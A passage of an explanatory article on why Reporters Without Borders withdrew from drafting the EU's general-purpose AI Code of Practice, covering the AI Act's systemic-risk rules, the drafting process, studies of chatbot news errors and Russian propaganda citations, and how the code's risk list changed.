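# Reporters Without Borders' withdrawal from drafting the EU general-purpose AI Code of Practice

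## The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI and how it was written

On 2 April 2025, Reporters Without Borders (RSF), a press freedom organisation based in Paris, withdrew from drafting the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. It objected that the drafts did nothing to protect the public's right to reliable information and that the technology industry had too much influence over them.

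The code is a voluntary document that shows companies developing general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Gemini, how to meet their duties under the AI Act, the EU's law on artificial intelligence. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. Much of the dispute over RSF's exit concerns what the Act counts as a "systemic risk" and how far a voluntary code can bind a company.

### What the Act requires of companies

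The Act treats AI systems, such as chatbots, separately from the AI models that run inside them. *The European Union's AI code of practice* (Marcelin and Apraxine, 2025), a briefing for members of the European Parliament, describes general-purpose models as ones that learn from very large quantities of data and can handle many kinds of task. The duties at issue here fall on the provider, the company that develops such a model and places it on the EU market.

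Article 53 requires every provider to keep technical documentation on the model for the authorities, give separate documentation to firms that build the model into their own products, have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the content used for training. Providers of certain open-source models are exempt from the documentation duties. None of the four duties concerns a model's output about the news, so the rules for models can cover harm to public information only through the Act's stricter duties for models with systemic risk.

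Article 55 sets out those stricter duties. A provider whose model carries systemic risk must evaluate it, assess and mitigate the systemic risks it may pose, report serious incidents and keep the model secure against attack.

A model falls into this group if it has "high-impact capabilities" or if the European Commission designates it, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). The Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. It presumes a model has them once its training has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (individual steps of arithmetic). A single chip performing a thousand trillion operations per second would take about 317 years to do that many. A provider can contest the presumption by showing, based on its model's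 capabilities, that the model poses no systemic risk.

The threshold is based on the amount of computation used to train a model, not on how many people get their news from it. A smaller model behind a popular chatbot would fall below the threshold and would not be classified as posing systemic risk unless the Commission designated it.

### The definition of systemic risk

The Commission's plain-language gloss is short: systemic risks are risks of large-scale harm from the most advanced models of the day, or from other models with an equivalent impact, as the European Commission puts it in its questions and answers on the subject. The legal definition in Article 3(65), which the reference site artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces, has more conditions in it:

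- The risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models.
- It must have a significant impact on the EU market. That impact can come from the models' reach, or from negative effects that are "actual or reasonably foreseeable".
- The negative effects can fall on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or "the society as a whole".
- The risk must be able to spread at scale across the value chain, which runs from the model through the products built on it to the people who use them.

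Most of this supports RSF's case. Freedom of expression and information is a fundamental right under Article 11 of the EU's Charter, and society as a whole seems to be harmed when people can no longer tell reliable news from invented news. A reasonably foreseeable harm is enough, even if it hasn't happened yet.

False information may not meet the first condition, that a risk be specific to high-impact capabilities, because small and old models can also invent a news story or garble a real one. On a strict reading, a risk that weaker models share fails this condition, so false information doesn't qualify. On a looser reading, false information meets the condition if advanced models make it much more harmful or convincing, even if weaker models can cause some of the harm. The definition alone doesn't settle which reading is right.

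Recital 110 partly helps with that. Recitals are the numbered explanations that precede the articles of an EU law. Courts use them to interpret the articles, but recitals impose no duties themselves. The European Commission's *Recital 110* page gives the full wording, which contains two lists of examples.

In the first list, the legislators give their own examples of systemic risks, including major accidents, disruption of critical sectors, negative effects on "democratic processes", and "the dissemination of illegal, false, or discriminatory content". The second list covers risks to which "international approaches" have so far drawn attention. These include chemical, biological and nuclear risks, offensive cyber capabilities, models that copy themselves, and "the facilitation of disinformation" with threats to democratic values and human rights. Between the two lists, the recital ties the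 size of systemic risks to a model's reach as well as its capabilities, which matters for products that hundreds of millions of people consult.

So it is hard to argue that the legislators meant to exclude false content from the concept entirely. But the recital is narrower than RSF wanted. Disinformation usually means deliberate deception, so a chatbot that misreports an article by accident fits better under "false content", a phrase the recital does not explain. The recital also does not mention a right to reliable information. The people writing the code had to turn these examples into a list of risks that companies must assess.

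### What a voluntary code can do

Article 56 of the Act gives the job of getting codes of practice written to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises providers of general-purpose models. The Office and the AI Board, on which each member state has a representative, had to ensure that the code covered at least the duties in Articles 53 and 55. Under the Act, the Office may invite providers and national authorities to take part in the drafting, and civil society organisations, industry and academia may support the process. The Office appointed independent experts as chairs and vice-chairs to write the code.

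Under the original rules, the AI Office and the Board then judged whether the finished code was adequate. The Commission could also approve it through an implementing act, a legal measure that would have given the code general validity across the EU. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July 2026, removed the Commission's power to approve codes this way. The Commission now assesses codes itself, "taking utmost account" of the Board's opinion. The legislators explained in a recital that they made the change because codes have limited legal effect and "do not grant a presumption of conformity".

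Signing the code does not give a company a presumption of conformity. Under such a presumption, the authorities take a company that follows a given document to be obeying the law. In the European Commission's *Call for Expression of Interest General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), the AI Office reserved this presumption for harmonised standards, the formal technical standards that European standards bodies write. Marcelin and Apraxine expected those for general-purpose models only "in a few years".

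Providers that sign the code, in whole or in part, can rely on it to demonstrate that they comply with the AI Act. In *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*, the European Commission promises these signatories less administrative burden and more legal certainty than providers who prove compliance in other ways.

A company that does not sign the code has the same duties as one that does. It has to show by "alternative adequate means" that it meets them, which in practice means building its own case and persuading the AI Office to accept it. Meta, the developer of the Llama models, refused to sign and chose this route. Companies can be fined for breaching the Act whether or not they signed the code. Eduverse's *Artificial Intelligence Act* gives the maximum fine for providers of general-purpose models as 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million.

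RSF stood to gain or lose depending on which risks the code named. If the code required every signatory to assess a risk, doing so would have become the working standard for most of the industry. Article 55 of the Act would still have required providers to assess systemic risks that the code left out, but a company could have followed the code to the letter without looking at them and had a reasonable argument that it had done what the AI Office expected.

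Article 56 required the code to be ready by 2 May 2025. If no adequate code was finished by 2 August 2025, the Commission could instead lay down common rules by implementing act, so the duties could still have been set out in detail if the drafting had collapsed.

### How the drafting worked

The AI Office opened the process in the summer of 2024 with a public consultation and a call for participants. Everyone it admitted joined the plenary, the full body of participants. According to the European Commission's *Participate in the drawing-up of the first General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, participants could comment during meetings or in writing within two weeks afterwards, and the chairs would synthesise their comments. The Office allowed nine months for the whole process.

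Nearly 1,000 people from model providers, firms that build on models, other industry, civil society and academia attended the online opening plenary on 30 September 2024, according to the European Commission's *The kick-off Plenary for the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024). Marcelin and Apraxine report nearly 1,400 participants in the first round of drafting, a higher figure probably because it covers the whole round rather than a single meeting. By March 2025 the Commission was citing around 1,000 stakeholders, including representatives of member states and outside observers.

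The plenary divided into four working groups, whose subjects Lacourt (2024), in *First draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, lists as follows:

- transparency and copyright
- identifying and assessing systemic risks
- technical measures against systemic risks
- governance measures against systemic risks

Thirteen chairs and vice-chairs led the groups. RSF's concern fell mainly under the second group, where the experts decided which risks companies would have to look for. Each group expected to meet three times. In each round of work, the chairs published a draft, the groups discussed it, participants sent written comments, and the chairs wrote the next version.

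The AI Office regarded providers as the code's "main addressees" and invited them to dedicated workshops with the chairs in every round, in addition to their seats in the plenary. The first workshop took place on 23 October 2024, three weeks before a first draft existed. It ran under Chatham House rules, which let participants use what they hear but forbid them to reveal who said it. In *First workshop with general-purpose AI model providers*, the European Commission promised everyone else in the plenary "high-level meeting minutes". Civil society participants could learn roughly what the companies had raised, but not which company had raised it. Critics later cited these workshops as a main example of unequal access.

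The chairs presented the first draft on 14 November 2024, drawing on the public consultation and the October workshop. The second followed on 19 December, and the European Commission's *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* set 15 January 2025 as the deadline for written comments. Participants had 27 days to comment, including Christmas and New Year, and the working groups began meeting again two days before the deadline. This schedule was tight for an organisation without a large policy staff.

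The third draft, published on 11 March 2025, contained 18 commitments, 16 of which applied only to providers of models with systemic risk. In the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025), the AI Office said this draft began the last drafting round. It gave participants until 30 March to comment in writing. The chairs also planned additional workshops for civil society organisations and for firms that build on other companies' models.

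RSF withdrew three days after the window for written comments closed. The chairs had one revision left to make, which they published as the final code.

### Publication, application and the 2026 amendment

The 2 May deadline passed without a code. Marcelin and Apraxine describe the timing as politically awkward. The Act dated from the Commission's previous term, and by spring 2025 the Commission had turned to cutting red tape and catching up with foreign competitors. Several European industries wanted to pause the Act's application. In July the Commission refused to move the legal deadlines, but it was willing to discuss when the code should take effect.

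The Commission published the final code on 10 July 2025. Of its three chapters, the ones on transparency and copyright are for all providers (European Commission, 2025). The third, on safety and security, is only for providers of models with systemic risk. Marcelin and Apraxine count 40 measures in all. The AI Office and the Board published their assessment of the code's adequacy on 1 August.

The duties for general-purpose models began to apply the next day, 2 August 2025, but providers of models already on the market have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission could not enforce the duties, including by imposing fines, until 2 August 2026.

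The 2026 amendment entered into force on 27 July, six days before those powers began. It postponed the Act's rules for high-risk AI systems, a separate category that covers uses such as biometric identification, to December 2027 and August 2028. It did not change either August date for general-purpose models, the definition of systemic risk, the duties in Articles 53 and 55 or the ceiling on fines. The Commission now enforces the same law that RSF and the chairs were arguing over in the spring of 2025, except for the change in who judges the code.

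## Why Reporters Without Borders left

On 12 June 2024, three days after the European elections and before drafting of the code began, RSF published seven recommendations on AI for the new Parliament. According to Stieffatre's *Reporters Without Borders believes that EU regulation on AI must take protection*, RSF welcomed the "historic progress" the EU had made on platforms and AI, but considered the right to information the blind spot of EU rules.

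### The seven recommendations of June 2024

RSF's *AI and the Right to Information* explains what each recommendation would have required:

1. The EU would treat AI systems with a structural role in spreading news as high-risk. This would cover the largest platforms and search engines, and chatbots that answer questions about the news. These systems would have to make reliable sources more visible, respect journalistic values such as accuracy and impartiality, and undergo independent evaluation.
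2. People who intentionally publish deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video) that cause harm, or that show someone without their consent, would face penalties, including criminal ones. AI providers would have to prevent their systems from generating such material.
3. Journalists and media outlets would have the right to know when AI companies use their work, to refuse, and to receive fair compensation, possibly through a tax on AI companies' revenue.
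4. Developers would have to spend on safety in proportion to what they spend on capabilities, and would be liable for harm their systems cause. For some violations of fundamental rights the liability would be strict, so a victim would not have to prove that the developer was at fault.
5. The EU would fund public-interest AI for news, including a large language model built on European media data.
6. The EU would work towards global rules for AI in the information space, with journalists taking part.
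7. Regulators would receive 10% of AI companies' annual budgets and would hold the pace of AI development to what safety measures can keep up with. The AI Office would mainly consult civil society and public research institutions.

The first recommendation depends on someone deciding which sources are reliable. RSF wanted to use self-regulation standards for this and gave as an example the Journalism Trust Initiative, a certification scheme it had launched. That would keep governments from judging the reliability of news outlets, but it would also give outlets certified under RSF's scheme an advantage over others.

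The code could not have met most of the demands on the list. The AI Act itself determines which systems are high-risk, and criminal penalties, taxes and liability rules need legislation. But the code could have required companies to assess harm to public information, bring in independent evaluators and respect publishers' refusals. The AI Office could also have met the demand about consultations without a new law, but it gave providers their own workshops with the chairs.

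### The statement of 2 April 2025

RSF said it left because of "the absence of safeguards for the right to information" and the technology industry's "overwhelming influence in the process", as quoted in Agence Europe's *Reporters Without Borders pulls out of European 'AI Code of Practice' negotiations*. RSF said six months of talks had brought no significant progress.

RSF's director general, Thibaut Bruttin, said the code "does not contain a single concrete provision" against the proven dangers that AI poses to access to reliable information (De La Feld, 2025, *Key part of EU AI law under attack from hi-tech industry*). He added that RSF had not been heard and would not play "les idiots utiles" (useful idiots), people who lend respectability to a project that doesn't serve their own aims. RSF did not want to be on the long list of participants that the Commission could cite as a sign of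 broad consultation.

De La Feld's article contains two misleading mistakes. It says RSF called the third draft "largely sufficient", which contradicts Bruttin's complaint; the word should be "insufficient". It also says RSF left an "advisory forum". RSF left the group of participants who were commenting on the code. The advisory forum is a separate body that the AI Act creates to advise the Commission and the AI Board.

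The word "concrete" matters in Bruttin's charge because the third draft invited companies to consider some risks to democracy and fundamental rights but didn't require them to assess any.

Neither the AI Office nor the Commission appears to have replied publicly to RSF's exit.

RSF said the drafts ignored three harms: deepfakes, propaganda and inaccurate output from language models. The evidence for these harms varies widely in quality and is strongest for inaccurate output.

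### Inaccurate answers about the news

When RSF left in April 2025, it was already reasonable to call this danger "proven". RSF's recommendations had cited tests in which Microsoft's Copilot made mistakes in 30% of its answers to factual questions about the 2023 Swiss and German elections. In February 2025, the BBC found significant problems in 51% of the answers four AI assistants gave to questions about the news.

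The BBC then repeated the exercise on a larger scale with the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters. For the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 22 broadcasters in 18 countries asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity the same 30 questions in late May and early June 2025. The questions came from real audiences, and each broadcaster asked the assistants to use its reporting where possible.

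Journalists rated the answers for accuracy, sourcing, context, the separation of fact from opinion, and whether the assistant had added its own judgements to the broadcaster's reporting. They did not know which assistant had produced each answer, according to DW, a German broadcaster that took part.

Of the 2,709 answers, 45% had at least one significant problem. The four assistants differed widely:

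| Assistant | Answers with any significant problem | Answers with a significant sourcing problem |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% |

The 45% figure covers all significant problems, including answers that had the facts right but gave no source or the wrong one. Significant inaccuracies affected 20% of answers, which is the better figure for RSF's complaint. Gemini's results also raise the overall rate of significant problems, which is about 34% for the other three assistants together.

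Some of the errors were serious. When Radio France asked whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute, Gemini presented lines from a satirical radio segment as fact and attributed them to Radio France. It also altered a quotation from the segment and linked to a British newspaper's video that contained none of the information.

The assistants did worst on fast-moving stories. Excluding sourcing problems, 48% of answers on whether Trump was starting a trade war had a significant problem, compared with 9% of answers on how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. The broadcasters also recorded only 17 refusals to 3,113 questions.

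One reason for caution is that public broadcasters compete with AI assistants for audiences, and the EBU used the study to ask for more control over how AI companies use its members' content. The blind rating helps, but it can't remove journalists' shared idea of what a good answer looks like. The study also tested finished products, while the code covers the models inside them. A wrong link may come from the search tool around the model, and better rules for models would not fix that.

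The results are also old, and the companies have since replaced the models behind all four assistants, so the figures are a poor guide to how often today's versions go wrong. In the BBC's own part of the research, the share of answers with significant problems fell from 51% to 37% between the two rounds. According to Gizmodo, Gemini improved most on accuracy, while ChatGPT and Perplexity did not improve. The EBU was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis, according to DW's *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, but no 2026 repeat appears to have come out.

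Meanwhile, more people are using AI chatbots for news. Advanced Television's *Trust in news hits record low* (2026), which summarises the Reuters Institute's annual survey, reports that 10% of respondents worldwide now do so, up three percentage points in a year. Among people under 35, the figure is 16%. Even if the error rate has halved since 2025, many people still get wrong answers.

### Propaganda

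Most of the recent tests concern Russian state media outlets, several of which the EU has banned since the invasion of Ukraine in 2022. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which studies extremism and disinformation, ran one of the more systematic audits, testing ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek (Maristany de las Casas, 2025, *Talking points*). The researchers used 300 prompts in English, Spanish, French, German and Italian on five topics related to the war (The Insider, *Study finds chatbots frequently cite Russian propaganda sources*).

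About 18% of the answers cited Russian state or pro-Kremlin sources. According to Odessa Journal, the rate was about 25% for prompts with manipulative intent and just over 10% for neutral ones. The neutral rate is a better guide to what ordinary users see. The researchers found such citations more often on topics with little reliable coverage, which they call "data voids". Pro-Kremlin networks can fill these gaps with their own material for a chatbot to find.

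The 18% figure, though, measures how often chatbots cite these sources, not how often chatbots mislead people. An answer about what the Kremlin claims might properly cite a Kremlin outlet without endorsing it.

Few users seem to follow the links. Espreso's *AI chatbots quietly driving hundreds of thousands of users to Kremlin propaganda* (2026) reports that chatbots sent at least 300,000 visits to eight Kremlin-linked sites in the last quarter of 2025. That is a little over 3,000 a day, which is tiny for services with hundreds of millions of users, but it excludes people who read the claim in the chatbot's answer and never clicked. The following summer, Nilsson-Julien (2026) reported that chatbots, including Gemini, were still citing pro-Russian propaganda from an outlet under EU sanctions.

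RSF then ran its own test, in June and August 2026. It asked six chatbots for news from RT, Sputnik and other sanctioned Russian outlets. Blick's *ChatGPT et d'autres IA ignorent les sanctions contre Moscou* (2026) gives the results:

- ChatGPT, Claude and Grok produced full press reviews with headlines, links and quotations, and did not always mention the sanctions.
- Gemini and Mistral's Vibe resisted at first but gave in after repeated requests.
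- Meta AI refused and pointed to the sanctions.

Euronews' *AI serves up content from Russia's sanctioned state outlets, RSF finds* (2026) reports that some of the chatbots carried on even after finding web pages stating that the outlets were under sanctions. OpenAI told RSF it took the findings seriously and would look more closely at the material.

RSF's test has a narrower scope than the 2025 audit. Someone who asks for RT's headlines knows what they are getting, so the test is better evidence that chatbots undermine the sanctions than that they mislead unsuspecting readers. RSF argues more convincingly that because Meta AI refused, the other chatbots could too. Meta is also the company that refused to sign the code. One chatbot is weak evidence, but the result suggests that signing the code has little to do with how a company handles this problem.

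Based on the results, RSF asked the Commission to investigate how far OpenAI is failing in its duty to prevent "systemic risks of disinformation" on ChatGPT, and called for infringement proceedings over the other chatbots. Both the AI Act and the Digital Services Act impose duties about systemic risks, the latter on very large platforms and search engines. RSF's complaint is about ChatGPT as a service, which fits the Digital Services Act better. If RSF had that law in mind, it is seeking a remedy outside the code.

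### Deepfakes and Article 50

The evidence on deepfakes is more limited. RSF's 2024 recommendations mention thousands of fraudulent advertising campaigns on Meta's platforms that used deepfake videos of well-known Danish journalists. RUSI's *The AI videos supercharging Russia's online disinformation campaigns* (2026) quotes Sophie Williams-Dunning, a researcher at the British think tank, who says Western governments could sanction RT and Sputnik, but campaigns built on AI videos give Russia "plausible deniability". These examples show that people use deepfakes to deceive, but not how many viewers believe them or whether they change anyone's mind about public affairs.

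Deepfakes are also the weakest part of RSF's case against the code, because the AI Act deals with them elsewhere. Under Article 50, companies that provide generative AI systems must mark their output as artificial in a machine-readable form. People and organisations that use these systems must disclose deepfakes, as well as any AI-generated text they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest. The code for general-purpose models did not have to cover Article 50, so its chairs could fairly have told RSF that labelling deepfakes was outside the code's remit.

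RSF had answered this objection before drafting started. In its 2024 recommendations, it called transparency "insufficient" because a deepfake can hurt the person it shows even when labelled, malicious users can avoid marking by using open-source tools, and AI detection tools are unreliable. RSF wanted companies to prevent harmful deepfakes, and a code about models could have included that duty. The detailed guidance on Article 50 was also still 14 months away when RSF left.

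That guidance is the Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content, which the Commission published on 10 June 2026. Like the code RSF withdrew from drafting, it is voluntary and was drafted by independent experts. *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Munch, 2026) describes the transparency code's two parts.

Providers that sign the first part commit to marking their systems' output and making the marks as hard to remove as they can. They must offer a tool that checks whether content is AI-generated and gives results an ordinary person can understand. The marking and detection must be reliable, hold up under varied conditions and work across different systems. Providers must test both before a system goes on the market.

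In the second part, deployers commit to putting a label or icon on deepfakes where people will notice it straight away. For obviously artistic, satirical or fictional works, they can disclose the deepfake in a way that doesn't spoil the work. AI-generated text on public affairs needs no label if a human has reviewed it and someone holds editorial responsibility for it. Media companies can rely on their existing editorial procedures to meet that condition.

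The code therefore partly addresses one of RSF's three problems with labelling, the lack of dependable detection tools. It does little about the other two. Someone who wants to deceive won't sign a voluntary code or add a label, and a label does not undo the harm to the person in the video.

Labels may also become less effective as they become more common. According to the European Commission, participants in the first workshop on deepfake disclosure warned of "information fatigue". In a nine-country survey reported in *AI is becoming an information gateway* (Simon, 2026), an average of 24% of people said they had seen an AI label in the past week.

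Propaganda mostly falls outside the transparency code, because the code's rules depend on who or what made the content, regardless of whether it is true. If a chatbot passes on an RT article that a human wrote, readers learn nothing about RT from a label marking the answer as AI-generated. A propaganda site that uses AI to write its articles can also skip the label if an editor reviews them and takes responsibility.

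The transparency code does not cover inaccurate answers. If a chatbot invents a quotation and attributes it to the BBC, its provider has still kept every commitment in the code as long as the answer carries the right mark. That leaves such errors to the systemic-risk duties in Article 55.

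## Which risks AI companies must assess

The chairs rewrote the list of systemic risks in every draft. False information was on the mandatory list in November 2024, but a month later the chairs had narrowed that entry to deliberate campaigns.

### From six mandatory risks to four

Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues (2024), in *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, told signatories to treat six risks as systemic:

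- cyber offence
- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- loss of control over autonomous models
- the use of models to automate AI research
- persuasion and manipulation
- large-scale illegal discrimination

The entry on persuasion and manipulation also covered "large-scale disinformation or misinformation" that threatens democratic values and human rights. The chairs gave election interference and "loss of trust in the media" as examples. Misinformation usually means false information that people spread without meaning to deceive, so the entry covered honest mistakes as well as propaganda. This wording was closer to what RSF wanted than anything the chairs wrote later. They hadn't settled on it, though, and in the same draft they asked participants which criteria to use in deciding whether a risk is systemic.

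In December the chairs split the risks into a mandatory and an optional list. The mandatory list had five entries, because the chairs had merged automated AI research into "loss of human oversight". The entry on manipulation still covered election interference and campaigns that distort public debate, but it no longer mentioned misinformation or trust in the media. Discrimination stayed on the mandatory list. The optional list included privacy, harmful content and any other large-scale effects on fundamental rights or democratic processes.

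The AI Office suggested in a note added to this second draft that the lists might fit better in its own guidelines, because "systemic risk" has to mean the same thing for every provider, including those that never sign the code.

In March, *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues, 2025) moved discrimination to the optional list, which left four mandatory risks. It also narrowed manipulation to "targeted distortion of the behaviour of persons" that led people to a decision they would not otherwise have made and was likely to cause significant harm on a large scale. The entry now mentioned large-scale fraud and the manipulation of powerful decision makers, but not elections or public debate. Democratic processes, freedom of expression and false content were on the optional list.

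The table shows the progress of five concerns through to the final code of July 2025. "Consider" means that a signatory must look at the risk but may conclude that it isn't systemic.

| Concern | First draft | Second draft | Third draft | Final code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulation | Mandatory | Mandatory | Mandatory, but narrower | Mandatory, and broader again |
| False information | Mandatory | Mandatory only within manipulation campaigns | Optional | Consider |
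| Democratic processes | Mandatory for election interference | Mandatory for election interference | Optional | Consider, and mandatory within manipulation |
| Discrimination | Mandatory | Mandatory | Optional | Consider |
| Other fundamental rights | Optional | Optional | Optional | Consider |

Under the third draft, a provider also had to select any other systemic risk that it could reasonably foresee its model posing, provided the risk was specific to the model's high-impact capabilities. Critics called these risks "optional", which isn't quite accurate. CAIDP, a policy organisation that took part in the drafting, used the word for the downgrading of fundamental rights, and a commentary in Tech Policy Press called the range of optional risks "shockingly broad". The law firm Gilbert + Tobin's phrase, "only if you find it", was closer to what the draft required.

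The chairs did a lot to encourage the critics' reading by heading the appendix "for potential consideration" and describing its contents as risks that providers "may choose to assess". Each company also judged for itself whether a risk met the condition, so a company that preferred not to assess a risk would rarely have had to.

### The chairs' reasons for a short list

The list changed mainly for a legal reason. Article 3(65) of the AI Act limits systemic risks to those specific to high-impact capabilities, and the chairs explained in the third draft that they had "sharpened" the list to match.

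They kept to this reading after the work ended. In a July 2025 statement, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they called the condition the "core component" of the definition. They had assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would face the systemic-risk duties, and they asked the Commission to clarify that those duties apply only to risks specific to the frontier of capabilities. CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) criticises the draft for interpreting the Act narrowly, to require that high-impact capabilities cause the risk.

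The chairs also thought that other laws dealt better with some of the risks they had taken off the list. They called those risks serious, but pointed to the AI Act's rules for AI systems, the EU's data protection law and the Digital Services Act. As Gilbert + Tobin summarise the reasoning, people can use a general-purpose model in far more ways than its developer can know about, so the companies that build products on it should be responsible for those uses. For example, a bank that screens loan applicants with a model can see whom it turns down, but the model's developer usually can't.

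The last reason, which the chairs gave in an explainer on the third draft, was to "make the AI Act compliance as easy as possible" by using a kind of safety framework that many companies already had. These frameworks are companies' own policies for testing models for dangerous capabilities. *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025) quotes the explainer. It is a joint letter in which 5Rights, ARTICLE 19, the Centre for Democracy and Technology Europe (CDT) and others opposed the change.

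AI companies' convenience mattered because the code was voluntary. Several of the largest providers had said they would not sign the second draft, according to the law firm Slaughter and May.

### The negotiators' letter

On 25 March 2025, eight days before RSF left, eight of the AI Act's negotiators wrote to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president in charge of technology policy. They included Brando Benifei, who had led the negotiations for the Parliament, and Carme Artigas, who had represented the member states. The others belonged to four political groups, ranging from the centre-right to the Greens.

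They objected that the third draft made the assessment of risks to fundamental rights and democracy "entirely voluntary", which they had never intended. They asked Virkkunen to reject the code if it stayed that way. The dangers they listed included providers that restrict freedom of information or make it easier to manipulate elections, which were similar to RSF's concerns.

In the negotiators' view, the Act separates the test for whether a model belongs in the systemic-risk group from the question of which risks its provider must assess. A model belongs in the group because of its capabilities or, if the Commission designates it, its reach and impact. The negotiators said the provider must then assess all risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. They accused the chairs of confusing the two issues by using the capability test for models to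 shorten the list of risks. They compared the Act with the Digital Services Act, under which a large enough platform must assess a broad set of risks to society.

The negotiators' charge of confusion fails as they put it, because the capability condition is part of the definition of systemic risk as well as of the rules for designating models. They quoted the part of Article 3(65) that mentions fundamental rights and society as a whole, but left out the condition before it. The part they quoted describes where the harm falls, but not every harm that falls there is systemic. Their account of what they meant is useful evidence, but a court would start from the text they passed.

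Their argument about reach is stronger. Suppose the Commission designates a model because hundreds of millions of people use it, even though its capabilities are behind the frontier. If "specific" means "found only in the most advanced models", the provider would have special duties but almost nothing to assess, which would be odd.

The chairs' own mandatory list also fits badly with such a strict reading, because it includes cyberattacks and manipulation. Weaker models can also help with cyberattacks and manipulate people. Listing these risks makes sense under the looser reading of "specific", which covers risks that more capable models make worse. But under that reading, the chairs needed another reason to leave out discrimination and false news.

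The risk of false news may depend on how capable a model is. More capable models tend to make fewer mistakes, so the risk could shrink as models improve. But people may also trust a better model more and check it less. Which effect is larger is an empirical question that can't be answered from the definition.

The negotiators also cited court rulings that only the legislature can decide the essential elements of a law. This argument has limited force against a voluntary code, because such a code cannot narrow Article 55. The chairs acknowledged this in the third draft's preamble.

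### The joint letter and the model-or-product argument

*Civil society's urgent warning* backed the negotiators, arguing that the third draft would let companies choose risks from a list instead of investigating what their models might do. It also warned that external evaluators would not examine the risks a company left out, and that the company could refuse to share information about those risks with firms building on its model. RSF did not sign the letter, but ARTICLE 19, which also campaigns for freedom of expression, did.

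They quoted an international scientific report on AI safety, which describes biased output, unreliability and privacy violations as "well established" harms. This is good evidence that the harms are real, but not that they meet the capability condition. If older models already cause a harm, it is harder to argue that the harm is specific to the most advanced ones.

The letter makes a stronger case on whether these harms should be assessed in the model or in the finished product. The signatories argued that model providers must assess systemic risks whatever duties the Act gives others. They added that risks to fundamental rights depend partly on how a developer trains and fine-tunes the model. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation that also signed the letter, compared models to car engines, saying that regulators set safety standards for the engine instead of certifying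 each vehicle built around it.

The Act supports them here, because Article 55 covers systemic risks from the "use" of a model as well as from its development. A harm doesn't fall outside the article just because it appears in a product. Cyberattacks also happen when a model is used, and the chairs kept those on the mandatory list. The claim that developers can't know about later uses is particularly weak for the chatbots RSF worries about, since OpenAI makes both ChatGPT and the models inside it, and Google does the same with Gemini.

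The engine comparison has limits, though. Testing the model alone would miss errors that come from the search tool around it. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, makes a similar point in *EU AI Act*, its comments on the first draft, warning that an "entirely model-level" approach could mishandle the risks with the most recent evidence behind them. This is a reason to test models inside the products people use rather than to take the risks off the list.

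The joint letter's signatories answered the argument about convenience by saying that only one of the company frameworks in the chairs' explainer seriously tried to address human rights and child sexual abuse material. Meta's and Google's left out bias and discrimination. A code built on these frameworks would have the same gaps. The signatories also pointed to MLCommons, an engineering consortium that had already listed hazards for general-purpose models, as proof that companies could identify a wider range of risks.

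The chairs had a legal basis for some way of limiting which risks companies must assess, but not for excluding discrimination and false content before anyone had examined a particular model. The arguments based on products and convenience add little support.

### How the final code identifies risks

Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, replaced the optional list with a procedure that every signatory with a systemic-risk model must follow:

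1. The company lists the risks its model could pose to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. It must draw on the chairs' examples, which include discrimination, democratic processes, "freedom of expression and information" and false content.
2. It analyses the nature and sources of each risk. Possible sources include a model's tendency to hallucinate, "to produce misinformation, or to obscure sources of information", as well as the number of people who use it.
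3. It decides which of these risks are systemic. Three characteristics are essential: the risk is specific to high-impact capabilities, has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread at scale.
4. Whatever the result, it adds four specified risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation.

The full assessment applies only to risks that get through this procedure. For each one, the company must write scenarios, test the model and estimate how likely and how severe the harm is. It may release the model only if it judges the risks acceptable.

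The critics won part of what they had asked for, since a company can no longer ignore fundamental rights and democracy from the start. Two of the additions are close to RSF's concerns. The text now mentions freedom of information as well as expression, and it lists misinformation and hidden sources as well as hallucination, which the third draft had mentioned alone. But discrimination didn't return to the mandatory list, and the capability condition stayed.

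The chairs also answered part of the argument about models versus products. Samwald and colleagues state that an assessment should cover the software around a model where the provider can reasonably foresee it. A provider that runs its own product on the model must also monitor the model in that product. For a chatbot, this could include the search tool, but only once the company has accepted that the risk is systemic.

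The company makes that decision itself. Before releasing the model, it must describe to the AI Office how it identified risks of all five types, so it can't skip this step unnoticed. But the code doesn't expressly require the company to give a reason for each risk it rejects.

The AI Office can influence signatories' risk assessments in advance, because they must take account of relevant information it sends them or publishes. It could send them the EBU's findings. The European Commission promised that, until August 2026, it would treat signatories that hadn't yet fully implemented the code as acting in good faith. It can now fine them for breaching the Act.

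### A targeted election campaign

Suppose a political group uses a model to run thousands of social media accounts before a national election. The accounts talk to voters, find out what worries each of them, and then try to persuade them not to vote.

The third draft required every signatory to assess harmful manipulation. This campaign fits that description well because it targets people through repeated exchanges and aims to change a decision. However, the chairs required only one scenario for each risk, so a company could have tested its model for large-scale fraud but not for election manipulation. It would also have been hard to apply the definition to a campaign that confused voters without changing what they did.

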